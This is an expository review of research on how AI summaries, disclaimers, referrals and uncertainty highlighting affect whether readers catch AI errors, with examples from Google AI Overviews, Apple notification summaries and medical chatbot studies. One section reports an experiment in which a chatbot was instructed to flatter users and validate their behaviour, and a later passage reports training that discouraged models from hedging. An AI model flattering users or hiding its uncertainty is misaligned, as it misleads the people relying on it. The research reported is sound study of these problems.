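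The raters judged how good the advice seemed, not whether it was correct, and shorter, plainer advice may well be just as accurate. The people who wrote the advice also had little at stake, as PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes. Their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and the early experiments asked them to imagine advising a friend. Later experiments found the same difference on topics that mattered to the participants personally.

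Shallow knowledge makes errors more harmful mainly because it gives readers less to check the next claim against. Somebody who has read three pages on home composting knows roughly what experts disagree about, and may notice when an answer contradicts all three. A car-shopping experiment in Blanchard and colleagues' review gives some support to this worry. People who searched with a language model that sometimes got product details wrong were more satisfied with the experience than people who used traditional search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

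### How often readers look further

On Google, readers rarely open the sources of an AI summary, though doing so could make up for what the summary leaves out. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app record it. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's results. The median length of these summaries was 67 words.

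| What users did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% is a slight undercount, since Pew tracked only the first three links in each summary. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some users may have seen a different page. "Ending the session" meant only leaving the browser for at least five seconds.

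The larger problem is that pages with a summary and pages without one answer different kinds of search. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of those with one or two words. Somebody who asks when the clocks go back needs one fact and has no reason to click. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), Pew's researchers later adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for each user's habits, and the differences remained. They still could not show that the summaries caused the drop in clicks, because people who type similar words may want different things.

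A randomized experiment at The Washington Post had more encouraging results. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website in autumn 2024. Some saw only ordinary results, while others also saw an AI answer that cited up to five articles, displayed above the results. With the AI answer, the share of searches leading to a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, but the share leading to a click on a cited article rose by 14 points. Readers shown AI answers also searched more often and opened 6% more articles overall. In both groups, readers ended the session after about 21% of searches.

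People do click on sources in some settings. Readers of a newspaper's website come to read articles, the sources all belong to a publisher they chose, and the news seldom fits into one paragraph, whereas Google users often want a quick fact. Page design may also matter, since some phones hide the sources of an AI Overview until the user taps "Show more".

Lee and colleagues also report that readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information. They counted an answer as consumed if it appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it. That assumption seems generous, because most people in the drug-website study claimed to have read risk text that they had barely looked at.

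Neither set of data shows whether readers clicked more when the summary was wrong. To find out, researchers would have to grade the summaries and compare click rates for accurate and inaccurate ones. A low click rate does no harm if the summary is right and complete, and even frequent clicking does little good if people mostly open sources out of curiosity about true statements.

### What gets lost in a medical conversation

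A chatbot user can ask follow-up questions, which might make up for a summary that is too short. Bean and colleagues tested this with about 1,300 members of the British public. They gave each person descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever sources they liked.

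When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models did well at naming conditions:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

As Blanchard and colleagues note, people with a model did no better than those relying on their ordinary resources.

Participants often didn't tell the model about symptoms that were in the description, so it had less information than when it was tested alone. In many conversations the model named a relevant condition, but the participant did not include it in the final answer. The models also tended to offer several possibilities, and participants were not good at choosing among them.

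Format mostly affects what is lost between the chatbot's answer and the user, not what the user leaves out of the question. For example, a man with a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain, might type, "bad headache since last night, light hurts my eyes". The chatbot does not know about the stiff neck or how suddenly the pain began, so it suggests migraine. It would have to ask how the headache started, and changing the layout of its answer would not help.

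Suppose instead that he mentions everything, and the chatbot lists migraine, tension headache and bleeding around the brain, in that order. He recognizes the first and goes to bed. It could help if the chatbot put the emergency first, with the instruction to call an ambulance, and the milder explanations later. But some people with migraines would then go to the hospital unnecessarily, so the order should depend on both how likely and how serious the emergency is.

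The models' accuracy limits what either remedy can achieve. Tested without participants, they identified the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, so even a perfect conversation would have left many participants with the wrong advice. Newer models may be more accurate and generate better questions, but the result is a reason not to infer a medical chatbot's safety from its exam scores.

### A summary with no room for a caveat

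The iPhone's notification summaries are an extreme case, because each item gets only a few words. Apple introduced them in 2024 to condense a stack of alerts from one app. That December, the BBC complained about a summary of its news alerts that falsely said Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The other two items in the notification were accurate. A summary of New York Times alerts read "Netanyahu arrested", when the newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

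The second summary left out the warrant and so reported an arrest that had not happened. A mistake in a notification is also harder for readers to correct than a misleading headline above an article, because the article is not in front of them, as it was for the students in Ecker's experiment. Someone who only glances at a locked phone sees just the headline and the name of a trusted news organization beside it.

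In January 2025 Apple suspended its summaries of alerts from news and entertainment apps. It also put the remaining summaries in italics to distinguish them from alerts the apps had written. Later that year, in iOS 26, it let users turn news summaries back on, with a warning that summarizing could change a headline's meaning.

Italics help readers see that the BBC did not write the summary, which protects the BBC's reputation. They are less useful for spotting the error. In the Mangione notification, italics would have covered one false item and two true ones, so a reader who took them as a warning would have doubted all three. A reader could have found the error within seconds by opening the stack and reading the original alerts, but only a reader with a reason to check would have done so.

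## General disclaimers on AI answers

A disclaimer on an AI answer looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong, as do the italics on Apple's notification summaries. It can still prevent harm if it leads people to check the answer and find the mistake, or to ask someone who knows better. But people have to see the disclaimer first, and Google made that unlikely for its health summaries.

### Google's health summaries

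AI Overviews have more than 2 billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). Google shows them especially often for medical questions. The search-data company Ahrefs found them on 44.1% of medical searches, more than double the rate for all searches (cited in Search Engine Journal, *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*).

In January 2026 the Guardian ran health searches and asked charities and medical experts to review the AI summaries. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that patients who followed it might not stay well enough to have treatment. Another summary wrongly listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid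 seeking help.

Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Google removes some of its AI summaries* describes a different fault, in which searches about liver blood tests produced lists of "normal" values that took no account of age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone whose result was abnormal for her age could have concluded that her liver was healthy. A caveat might have fixed this summary, since the values could have been right for some readers, but the diet advice was wrong for the patients it addressed.

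Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots. It said the summaries linked to reputable sources, recommended expert advice and were about as accurate as its other search features. Google then removed summaries from some health searches, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Removing a summary protects readers from its errors but also removes its correct information, though readers can still open the ordinary results.

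Google had said that AI Overviews would "inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". But *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of a February report by the Guardian, says that the summary people saw first had no disclaimer. To find one, they had to click "Show more" and read to the end of the longer text. There, a notice in smaller, lighter type said that the text was "for informational purposes only", that people should see a professional for advice or a diagnosis, and that "AI responses may include mistakes".

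Google did not deny any of this. A spokesperson said that the summaries themselves often mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate". Such advice may well be more useful than a general disclaimer because it concerns the reader's own problem. But the same system writes both the advice and the errors, so it may fail to recommend a doctor when it wrongly reassures the reader.

Many people must have left without seeing the notice. In Pew's browsing data, users ended their session after about a quarter of the pages with an AI summary, and anyone who left right after the first few lines would not have reached it. The notice's placement would also do badly under the FDA's prominence rule for drug advertisements, though that rule doesn't apply to Google's summaries. According to *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026), Google now allows advertisements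 for some pharmaceutical products in AI Overviews. A company that advertises a prescription drug there must present the drug's risks prominently, but the AI answer next to the advertisement can discuss the same drug without doing so.

It is unclear whether Google has since moved the health disclaimer. Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, is franker than the notice. It says that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place, but few searchers are likely to read the page. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* that in October 2026 even the words "AI Overview" were missing from some summaries on desktop computers, though they still appeared on phones.

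### How often models say they are not doctors

Chatbots can put a disclaimer in the answer itself, where readers are more likely to see it, but they seem to do so less often than they used to. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models on 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines. The study put each question to each model three times and counted the answers stating that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

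| Year of the model | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Several, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | 0.97% |

Each year's figure is an average for models from that year, all tested between February and April 2025. The averages also depend heavily on individual models. The figure for 2022 comes from one model, and most of the figure for 2024 comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. Still, the rate also fell within companies. Google's dropped to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave no disclaimers.

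The disclaimers were less common on topics where mistakes are most dangerous. Across all the models, they appeared in 2.5% of answers to medication questions and 4.8% of those about emergencies, compared with 14.1% of those about symptoms and treatment. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of these answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks like an error. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, so even if the other three models gave almost none, the average across all four should be about 10%.

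Models that diagnosed the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues see a danger in this, because people may overestimate a model that is accurate but not infallible. But as a system improves, a general warning leads readers to reject more right answers, which is a reason to accept fewer disclaimers. Whether the decline in disclaimers has done harm therefore depends on what they were achieving.

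The count also leaves out any standing notice that users may see on a chatbot's website, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", because the researchers reached the models through programming interfaces. They deliberately excluded advice to consult a doctor as well, because it does not describe the model's limits.

### Referrals to a doctor

That exclusion makes a large difference. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, describes a study that counted both. It used 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. A doctor and a psychologist sorted them by urgency, and in July 2025 the researchers put them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They placed each of the 908 answers in the highest of five categories that it reached:

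1. No disclaimer or referral.
2. A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor".
3. Advice to see a doctor if the symptoms persist, worsen or change.
4. Advice to see a doctor.
5. Advice to see a doctor urgently.

In 97% of the answers, the model indicated that the person should consult a professional. For GPT-4o, Claude and Grok, 88% to 89% of each model's answers reached one of the top two categories, compared with 74% for DeepSeek.

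Grok 3's answers never included a statement that it was not a doctor in Sharma's test, but in this study they nearly always referred people to one. The different questions may explain some of this, since undiagnosed symptoms call for a referral more often than a question about a drug interaction does. Even so, some models' answers seem to have lost the disclaimer and kept the practical advice. The advice is probably more useful, because a man with chest pain who reads only "I am an AI" still has to work out whether to call an ambulance.

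Unlike a fixed disclaimer, a referral can also indicate how urgent a case is. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases, and Claude usually told people with high-urgency symptoms to seek help at once. The models were worse at telling people when they could stay at home. About a third of the questions described symptoms suitable for self-care or a delayed appointment, yet GPT-4o, Claude and Grok mostly told these people to see a doctor too. Someone with a mild rash may then make an unnecessary visit or learn to ignore such advice.

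Reis and his colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the answers, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample was only moderate for some models. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but it is hard to imagine GPT-4o making enough sorting errors to overturn the 97% figure.

Somewhat newer models still give disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found them in 82.8% of text answers to questions about low back pain, including every text answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the questions came with medical images, the overall rate fell to 28%, and ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave none. The image part had only five questions, but it suggests a strange gap, because the study also found the models' reading of images inconsistent with their reasoning about text.

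How often the same model gives a disclaimer can vary widely between tests. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports that GPT-4o gave an explicit disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. Using a similar definition, Sharma and colleagues found one in at most 11.7% of GPT-4o's answers about mammograms. The wording of the question, the kind of image and the version of the model could all contribute to the difference. A single percentage for "AI disclaimers" therefore means little. All of these models are also now more than a year old.

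Disclaimers would help readers tell good answers from bad ones if models mostly added them to the bad ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined this with ten invented eye emergencies. Across the cases, DeepSeek R1's rate of potentially harmful answers had almost no correlation with its rate of disclaimers. A user of that model who checked only the answers with disclaimers would have caught few more errors than someone who checked the same number at random.

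### Warnings about flattery

The largest recent experiment on AI warnings concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot, such as a time they had excluded someone. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the person's behavior as reasonable and justified.

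A quarter of the participants saw no banner. The others saw one of three above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The basic banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact banner repeated the sycophancy warning and added that such behavior harms people's relationships and well-being.

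After eight turns of conversation, participants rated the chatbot. They also said whether they had been in the right and whether they intended to apologize or otherwise repair the conflict. The table gives the difference from the group without a banner, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
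| Trust in its performance | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

None of the changes in the last two rows was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that explicit warnings change what people think of the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them. The basic banner, the kind of notice some legislators want to require, had no detectable effect on any measure. Most participants probably already knew they were talking to a machine.

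The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The impact banner lowered trust in the chatbot's performance and people's belief that they were in the right by nearly the same amount, 0.11 and 0.09 standard deviations. The second estimate is less certain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about, and the interval includes a fall of that size. They can be more confident that the banner did little for people's intention to make amends, because that interval excludes an improvement of 0.15. The experiment does show that any benefit was small, even though the warning described the chatbot's fault exactly and stayed on the screen the whole time.

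One explanation is that the flattery worked through feelings. The banners did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and someone who enjoys being told she was right may trust the chatbot less but still believe what it told her. People may also accept that a chatbot misleads others but doubt that it has misled them.

Both explanations fit a quarrel with a friend better than a question about a drug dose. A person can look up the maximum dose of ibuprofen, but not whether she should have invited her cousin. A warning that prompted people to check might therefore do more against factual errors than against flattery. Ibrahim's team leaves that question open.

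### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the familiar notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis per case. The student then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other diagnosis and could change the answer. Half the students saw a prominent warning with the feedback: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

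Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The researchers suggest that the warning made little difference because these students hardly trusted ChatGPT to begin with. The students gave its advice about half the weight that people typically give to advice in such experiments.

The result is also less precise than the two similar percentages suggest. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of students change their minds without a warning, this interval is compatible with anywhere from about 8% to about 32% changing their minds with one. The warning could have halved the influence of AI advice without producing a detectable difference.

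Both diagnoses were defensible, so neither changing a diagnosis nor keeping it was a clear sign of relying on ChatGPT too much or too little. The warning may have made students think harder. With it, 60% of those who kept their diagnosis explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% without it, though the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, counting changed answers would miss it.

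In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, to measure how far an AI-written article that was actually misleading affected readers' reasoning about its subject. In the first, a simple disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading had no effect. A stronger message designed to lower trust in AI did lower it in both experiments, but it didn't significantly reduce the article's influence.

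A debunking, which told people after they had read the article what was wrong with it, did reduce the article's influence. Together with the advance message, it removed the influence entirely. This makes sense, because a reader who knows only that AI can be misleading still doesn't know which sentence to disbelieve. But an AI company can't attach a correction to a mistake it doesn't know about, so it falls back on a general warning.

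Other research on advance messages is more favorable. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* reports that brief explanations of how AI systems work and go wrong reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. However, the explanations may also have made true statements less credible. Labels had much less consistent effects, which depended on their design and wording, and could backfire.

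### The evidence on general warnings as a whole

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organization to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. More specific information worked better. In one set of experiments, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail.

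The conclusion about general warnings rests on only a few of those studies, chiefly Kiyak's, Spearing's and an experiment by Bo and colleagues. In that experiment, a disclaimer and two other measures sometimes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve people's choice of which advice to follow. These results can fairly be called weak and mixed, but they don't show that general warnings are useless, especially as two of the three studies found little effect in settings where an effect would have been hard to detect.

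The reviewers also point out that companies work against their own small-print disclaimers when they advertise their assistants as reliable, because this gives customers a reason to think that someone has already checked the answers. A disclaimer may not protect the company either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The FDA takes a similar view of misleading passages in drug advertisements.

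### Where the disclaimer goes

Critics mostly wanted Google to move the disclaimer. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan asked for it "right at the top", in type as large as the rest of the text. Research on drug advertisements and warning labels gives good reason to expect that more people would notice it there, but there is hardly any evidence on whether they would make better decisions.

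*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) directly tested the placement of disclaimers. Its 52 participants read short paragraphs of general information about finance, health or AI systems, and rated how strongly the disclaimer influenced their opinion, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly). The health disclaimer was "This is general information, not medical advice."

| Placement of the disclaimer | Average influence, 1 to 5 |
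|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| After the paragraph, ordinary type | 3.23 |
| Before the paragraph, as a banner | 3.26 |
| After the paragraph, bold | 3.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant, and they would be hard to interpret even if they were. People who had seen no disclaimer (first row) still rated its influence at 3.12, slightly above the middle of the scale. They may have picked a middling answer because the question made no sense in their case, or remembered a disclaimer from an earlier paragraph. Whatever the reason, it probably also explains most of the score in the other three rows.

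The sample was also small, with roughly 90 ratings for each placement, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of a third of a point. Todkar had removed the banner's red border after a pilot because people found it distracting, so he did not test the version they were most likely to notice.

The study's main problem is that it included no planted errors, which a larger sample would not have fixed. The paragraphs were meant to be sound, and participants rated their trust in them at 3.94 out of 5. A banner that lowered that rating would have made people doubt correct information. To show that a disclaimer at the top is safer than one at the bottom, an experiment would need to mix some wrong answers with the right ones and give participants a decision that depended on telling them apart. No stronger test of placement seems to have appeared so far.

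One participant in the study said that the disclaimer increased their confidence in the information because it made the AI seem aware of its own limits. If many people react this way, a more prominent disclaimer could make a wrong answer more persuasive, a possibility that critics of Google should take seriously. Todkar calls this effect a transparency paradox, but a few remarks from a small survey cannot show how common it is.

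### The case for disclaimers

The best evidence in favor of disclaimers predates today's chatbots. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, had 32 people read medical questions aloud to four simulated voice assistants. All the advice they heard was dangerous for the person described. In one case, someone on a blood thinner asked what to take for a headache, and the assistant suggested painkillers such as Advil (ibuprofen) and aspirin. After half the answers, the assistants added that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

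Participants then said they would contact a health professional after 19 of the 64 answers with a disclaimer (30%), compared with 4 of the 64 without one (6%). Unlike "AI can make mistakes", this disclaimer named somebody who could catch the error. It was also spoken, so people couldn't skip it as they might skip gray type at the foot of a page.

Despite the gain, people still said they would follow the harmful advice 54 times out of 128 across all the conditions. Contacting a doctor was also always a good idea, because every answer was harmful. If the assistants had been right most of the time, the same disclaimer might have sent many people to a doctor unnecessarily. The participants were also acting out somebody else's problem, and saying that they would call a doctor took no effort.

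Bickmore and colleagues also had the assistant repeat the question before answering, either correctly or in garbled form. People followed the harmful advice after 33 of the correct repetitions but only 21 of the garbled ones, and were more likely to look for further information after a garbled one. The garbling was evidence that something had gone wrong with that particular answer, whereas the correct repetition reassured people about advice that was just as dangerous.

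A more recent survey found no consistent benefit from disclaimers. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers to health questions and asked whether they would seek a second opinion. For the seven answers with a disclaimer, between 50.4% and 88.7% said yes. The highest figure was for an answer that called heartburn "never dangerous" and told the user to ignore it. Most participants recognized that advice as wrong, so they would probably have wanted a second opinion even without the disclaimer. It was also the only one of the five inaccurate answers with a disclaimer, so the survey can't show whether disclaimers help people with bad advice in particular.

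Newcomers may benefit more from disclaimers than the people in these experiments. A medical student who already distrusts ChatGPT learns nothing from a reminder that it makes mistakes, but someone using a chatbot for the first time might. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, partly because it seems magical to them. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people interact with AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Guardian's Gregory (*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*) that disclaimers interrupt automatic trust and prompt people to engage more critically. That effect is most plausible for newcomers, and an experiment that averages over everyone could miss it.

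Disclaimers are also easy to add. A company can attach one sentence to every answer without knowing which answers are wrong, but it has to find out before it can add a caveat or a correction. Each disclaimer takes the user a few seconds to read, and this time adds up over many answers. Some of Bickmore's participants complained that the disclaimer made a spoken answer longer and more confusing, and several said they would stop taking it seriously if it came every time, as research on habituation would predict. Others, including one who summed it up as "Cover Yourself", saw it as the company protecting itself.

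These complaints support saving the disclaimer for questions where a mistake could do serious harm, and wording it as a referral. For the liver-test search, "Ask the doctor who ordered this test what your result means" would take no longer to read than Google's notice and would send people to someone who knows their age and history. It would still help them if the values in the summary were wrong.

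Outsiders cannot currently find out whether putting the disclaimer at the top would prevent much harm. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health advice hurts someone, there is no record of it outside the platform and no channel for reporting it. Google, by contrast, could show the disclaimer at the top to some users and at the bottom to others, and compare how often each group opened a medical source after accurate and inaccurate summaries.

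## Marking uncertainty at the doubtful claim

A general disclaimer leaves readers to guess which claim might be wrong. An uncertainty mark, such as coloring a number red or starting a sentence with "I'm not sure, but", shows them which claim is in doubt. If most of the marked claims are false, readers can doubt those and keep using the rest of the answer.

### How a system produces a mark

The system first needs an estimate of how likely each claim is to be right. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three common ways to get one:

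- **Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the chosen token had a low probability, the system treats it as uncertain.
- **Repeated sampling.** The system asks the model the same question several times and measures how well the answers agree.
- **Self-report.** The system asks the model to state its confidence, for instance as a percentage.

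The developer then chooses a threshold, and the system colors or hedges every claim whose confidence falls below it. Suppose a model writes a drug's name in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Villavicencio's team takes the geometric mean of such probabilities, which gives the name a confidence of 71%. The name would turn red at a threshold of 75% but not at 70%. A higher threshold catches more errors but also marks more true claims.

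None of these methods measures truth directly. A token can have a low probability just because a synonym would also have fit, and a false date can have a high probability because it appears on many websites. Repeated sampling exposes random guesses, since a model that invents a painter's birth year will probably invent a different one next time. It doesn't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. When models state their own confidence, they tend to overstate it.

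Confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, claims given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Even perfectly calibrated scores may not help readers find errors. If a system gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the wrong answers have the same score as the right ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

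### How a poor mark can make an error more convincing

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the daily limit for ibuprofen is 2,400 mg and that food makes the drug easier on the stomach. The dose is twice the over-the-counter limit, but the model gives it a high probability, perhaps because it appears in texts about prescription doses. The model splits its probability in the second claim between "food" and "milk", so a system that highlights low-probability words colors "food" red. A reader who sees one red word may conclude that the system has checked the rest, including the dose.

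In an invented example, readers accept 80% of all claims when none are marked. When doubtful claims are marked, readers accept 40% of those and 90% of the rest, because they take the absence of a mark as a sign that a claim is reliable.

| | False claims marked | True claims marked | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | – | – | 80% | 80% |
| Good estimate | 70% | 5% | 55% | 88% |
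| Poor estimate | 10% | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The good estimate raises discrimination from zero to 33 percentage points. The poor one leaves it at zero and makes readers accept more false claims than they would in plain text. With these acceptance rates, marks reduce overreliance only if they appear on more than 20% of the false claims.

*SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty for individual passages, warns that readers may reasonably infer that somebody has checked the unmarked text. How readers actually treat unmarked text seems to depend on the kind of mark.

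### Colored words and numbers

In the most encouraging experiment, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to compare pairs of SUVs with an AI search tool that used GPT-3, now a very old model. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group saw measurements in red if their token probability was 50% or less. A second group also saw the other measurements in green, and a third saw no colors.

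In the first two comparisons, the tool was mostly right and all three groups did about equally well. In the third, its first answer often gave the wrong cargo space. Of the people who saw no colors, 26% chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colors.

The colors therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, mainly by prompting them to check. Among participants who asked for the whole comparison in their first query and saw colors, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question in the second comparison, where the tool was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. Without colors, 2 of 19 did so in either comparison. The colors had no clear effect on how reliable people thought the tool was, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the benefit.

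The researchers made both the marking and the checking unusually easy. They gave the model the true measurements for everything except the first query of the third comparison, so the errors tended to appear in red and a second query usually corrected them. In ordinary use, a system may color the wrong numbers or repeat its mistake when the user asks again. The experiment shows what accurate marks can achieve, but not how often a real system would produce them.

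A later test with GPT-4o had less success. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and two photographs of jars, in which they had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. Participants answered alone, saw good or bad advice from the model, and answered again. The advice came in four versions:

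- plain advice
- the same advice with a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information"
- the same advice with uncertain words in red or pink
- an implicit answer, which gave the argument or calculation but left participants to draw the conclusion

The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the LSAT questions when they had first chosen a different one:

| Version | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Discrimination (points) |
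|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens cut reliance on bad advice by 18 points and on good advice by 14, so it mostly made people warier of the advice in general. Participants who saw the highlighting also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. One likely reason is that a low token probability reflects uncertainty about word choice, while the flaw in a bad LSAT argument is usually in the reasoning.

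Only the disclaimer significantly improved people's choice of which advice to follow. This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same on every answer. It may have prompted people to reread the question, where a careful reader can find the flaw in an argument. But the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the disclaimer didn't clearly help with the jars.

In the jar task, the implicit answer seems to have done harm. People given it moved at least halfway toward the estimate in 45% of cases, whether the estimate was good or bad. With plain advice, they did so for 80% of good estimates and 61% of bad ones. The decline in people's ability to tell good estimates from bad was not statistically significant. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people ignored the advice because they did not want to do the last calculation themselves.

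Villavicencio's team then tested marks at three levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw a heat map that colored uncertain words. A fourth group saw no marks. Everyone could search the web or open links.

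The heat map made people agree with the AI more often. Most words in a heat map may stay pale, which could make the whole answer look sound, though the study did not test this explanation. The step-by-step diagram made people search the web and open links less. No format reliably improved accuracy. Each format also used its own method of estimating uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences between them.

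Highlighting can also make people more cautious without helping them tell right claims from wrong ones. Li and Aral found that it lowered trust whether the stated confidence was high or low.

### Hedges in the sentence

A system can also express doubt in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people only the openings of answers to obscure questions about capital cities, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's". People relied on both the confident openings and plain ones, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. So readers may take an answer without a hedge as a confident one even if the system has not estimated its confidence.

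Models from 2023 rarely hedged unless the user asked them to. Zhou's team traced this partly to training on human ratings, since raters were less likely to prefer answers with hedges. A reward model, which scores answers during such training, gave plain statements an average of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

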